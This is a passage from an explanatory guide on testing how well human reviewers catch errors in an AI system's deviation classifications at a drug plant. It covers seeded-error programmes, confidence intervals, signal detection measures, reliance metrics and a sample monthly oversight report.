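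High agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The approvers at Bhandari's packaging site accepted every class the AI assigned, so they could have had a perfect agreement rate. A plant should compare judgements that reviewers saved before seeing the AI's class, though even then two people may share a misunderstanding.

### Running a seeded-error programme

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are rare. Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain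 and pass a test before they resume screening.

Test images do not always look realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 test images, and estimated that 34% of such images contained something unrealistic, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay in plain view on a purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. If screeners learn to recognise fakes, they can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

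A plant can make its tests more realistic by basing them on errors its AI has made. For example, it can copy an old deviation that experts reclassified and restore the AI's original wrong class. The test set should include omissions as well as wrong facts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Several AI systems together caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may struggle with different errors, but after Purolea it makes sense to test whether they notice missing facts.

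The plant also needs clean cases, in which the AI is right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overrule it. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have done well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design for testing AI reviewers of scientific papers. Each paper had one clean copy and three copies with a few planted errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant. The planted errors may still differ from naturally occurring ones.

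The example plant could place 5 seeded errors and 5 clean test cases among its 120 deviations each month, on random days. At 25 minutes each, the tests would take about 4 hours and raise the reviewers' workload from 83% to 90% of their available time. That is above the 85% ceiling suggested for the SOP, so the plant would need about 4 more hours of reviewer time a month.

In a drug plant, a fictional deviation in the official records would itself be a data integrity problem. The following steps keep tests separate:

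1. The quality unit approves each test case and stores it with the correct class in a separate library.
2. The audit trail labels the case as a test from the start, but the reviewer's screen does not.
3. The software blocks anything the case would normally set off, such as a batch hold or a message to the filling line.
4. When the reviewer saves a final class, the software reveals that the case was a test and moves the result to a separate log.
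5. Each month, someone checks that every inserted case has left the queue and that none counts towards coverage.

If the software can't do this reliably, the plant should use a simulated queue. That is safer for the records, but reviewers then know that every case is a test and will probably try harder.

The plant should tell reviewers that the live queue includes test cases, roughly how often they appear, and how the results are used, but not which cases are tests. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar covert check, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to see whether human review is meaningful. The EDPS checklist recommends regular tests only where they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and says failures should lead to systemic reviews, "not scapegoating".

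Individual results are also too imprecise to justify punishing a reviewer. If two reviewers split 60 seeded errors a year, each sees about 30. A reviewer who catches 24 has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%, which is too wide to rank the two. Draft Annex 22 would have firms monitor some reviewers' performance. The team's results could help with that, but a single missed test is poor evidence about one person's performance.

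### What 48 out of 60 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 48 of the 60 errors in a year. A common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96. For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 60, it gives about 68% to 88%. The plant can say that reviewers catch most errors of this kind, but not whether they meet a target of 85%. To narrow the interval to about 5 points either side, it would need roughly 250 seeded errors, or four years of tests at this rate.

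As in the packaging example, the total also depends on the mix of errors:

| Seeded error | Shown | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact altered | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Written criteria misapplied | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64–95% |
| A fact left out | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| All | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |

A plant should therefore fix the mix in advance and report each kind separately.

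Seeding 60 errors shows whether reviewers with a 2% override rate are catching every AI error or only a fifth of them. They should catch nearly all of the seeded errors in the first case and about 12 in the second.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can catch a larger share of errors just by overruling the AI more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, the general willingness to report an error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

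When a reviewer overrules a wrong output, that is a hit. When they overrule a right one, it is a false alarm. Sensitivity (*d*′) and the criterion (*c*), the usual measure of response bias, are

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

In these formulas, *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a positive *c* means reluctance to report errors.

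| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs overruled | *d*′ | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

B catches more errors than A but is no better at recognising them. C catches as many errors as A but raises four times as many false alarms.

The remedies differ too. A reviewer with low sensitivity may need better evidence on the screen, clearer criteria or more training. If a reviewer has good sensitivity but rarely objects, the plant should look at production targets, pressure to release batches and forms that make overriding the AI laborious. For a critical decision, the plant may well prefer B to A.

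### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Two related measures from research on reliance are over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that many also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, which does not show whether they were right to do so.

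Over-reliance has a weakness of its own, because it includes errors that the reviewer would have made alone. If reviewers record a first judgement, as in the example plant's SOP, two further measures can isolate the effect of seeing the advice:

- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the reviewer stayed right.
- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

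Suppose the plant's 60 seeded errors and 60 clean cases gave these results:

| AI's class | Reviewer's first class | Cases | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 46 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 51 | 51 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 6 |

Relative self-reliance is 46/50 (92%), and relative AI reliance is 6/9 (67%). Reviewers missed 12 seeded errors. In 4 of them, they gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's class, and in the other 8, they were already wrong before they saw it. A warning about automation bias would do little for those 8, but practice with the criteria might help.

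A plant can't easily compare such figures with published ones, because the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. Half the studies acknowledged problems with recruiting laypeople or using tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

### How far test results carry over to real work

People miss errors more often when errors are rare, so a test that makes them more common can seriously overstate how well reviewers catch them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and luggage. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell whether a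 target was present) did not clearly change. In earlier experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The true effect may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. A plant should still expect reviewers to do better in a test full of errors than in an ordinary week.

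Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether frequent fake targets could improve cancer screening. Participants, mostly students, searched simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image, but extra images with known targets raised the share containing a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images. With the more realistic simulated tumours, people reading the extra images probably found more of the real targets, but their false alarms rose almost threefold and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

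Frequent tests may therefore make reviewers more willing to overrule the AI without making them better at spotting its errors. That willingness could be useful in critical decisions, but it lasts only as long as the tests do. Chen and Howe cite research in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen cases. A plant that ran a burst of tests just before an audit would get a better result than its reviewers normally achieve.

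The test cases raise the share of wrong AI outputs at the example plant only modestly, from about 7% of deviations (real errors alone) to 10%. If the plant ran the whole year's tests in one month, that month's share would be 28%.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, telling people after every case whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that no target was present. Periodic summaries didn't have this effect, though the evidence on them comes from a single publication. It seems safer for the plant to tell reviewers immediately that a case was a test, but discuss the results monthly.

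Even a careful testing programme can overstate how well reviewers perform. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whereas screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study missed 12% of projected threats. The places and tests differ, so these figures don't show how much projected images overstate screeners' performance, but they are a reason not to assume that the two rates match.

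The plant can compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors with how often they catch real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect in AI-generated work during review, after review or after production. If the plant's reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors but half of the known real errors surface only after review, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot. The catch rate for real errors is likely to be overstated too, because it leaves out errors that are never found.

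Most of this research is about people searching images, so it applies fairly directly to inspectors looking for cracks or colonies, and less directly to someone reading deviation reports.

### The plant's monthly report

The report below covers the month when one reviewer was away. The figures and limits are invented, and a plant should set its own limits from at least several months of data.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Action if the result crosses the limit |
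| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Batch releases** | | | |
| Full record opened | 40/40 | Below 100% | Hold the batch and review it again |
| **Deviations** | | | |
| Coverage | 120/120 | Below 100% | Reopen the case and find out how it took effect |
| All required evidence opened | 72/120 = 60% | Below 95% | Hold linked batches and reread the cases |
| Reviews under 10 minutes | 48/120 = 40% | Above 5% | Check staffing and reread a sample |
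| Overrides | 7/120 | Fewer than 6 or more than 19 | Check for changes in the AI, the cases or the reviewers |
| Overrides that were right, past 12 months | 74/139 = 53% | Below 40% | Reread the wrong overrides and check the screen and criteria |
| Agreement in blind second reviews, past 12 months | 92%, κ = 0.69 | κ below 0.60 | Clarify the class definitions |
| Seeded errors caught, past 12 months | 48/60 = 80% | 42 or fewer | Add a second reviewer and train on the errors missed |
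| Right outputs overruled in tests, past 12 months | 3/60 = 5% | More than 9 | Check the evidence and criteria |
| Serious AI errors found after review | 0 | Any | Trace the fault and recheck similar cases |
| **Decisions AI makes alone** | | | |
| Real problems among closed complaints reread | 0/30 | Any | Stop closing similar complaints automatically |
| Contaminated plates among cleared plates reread | 0/100 | Any | Stop automatic clearing and reread plates still in the laboratory |

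The override limits assume an average of 12 overrides a month, and chance alone would put about 3% of normal months outside them. If the true catch rate stayed at 80%, reviewers would catch 42 or fewer of 60 seeded errors about 4% of the time. With this many limits, the plant will get some false alarms, so it should usually start by looking at the cases.

Two results crossed their limits this month, and both concern the same 48 deviations. Coverage was complete and the number of overrides was within its range. The catch rate could not have revealed much either, because only 5 of its 60 seeded errors came from this month.

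The head of quality should hold every unreleased batch linked to those deviations and have a qualified reviewer reclassify the deviations from the original evidence. At 20 minutes per deviation, this would take about 16 hours. The reviewer should start with the deviations linked to any batches already on sale.
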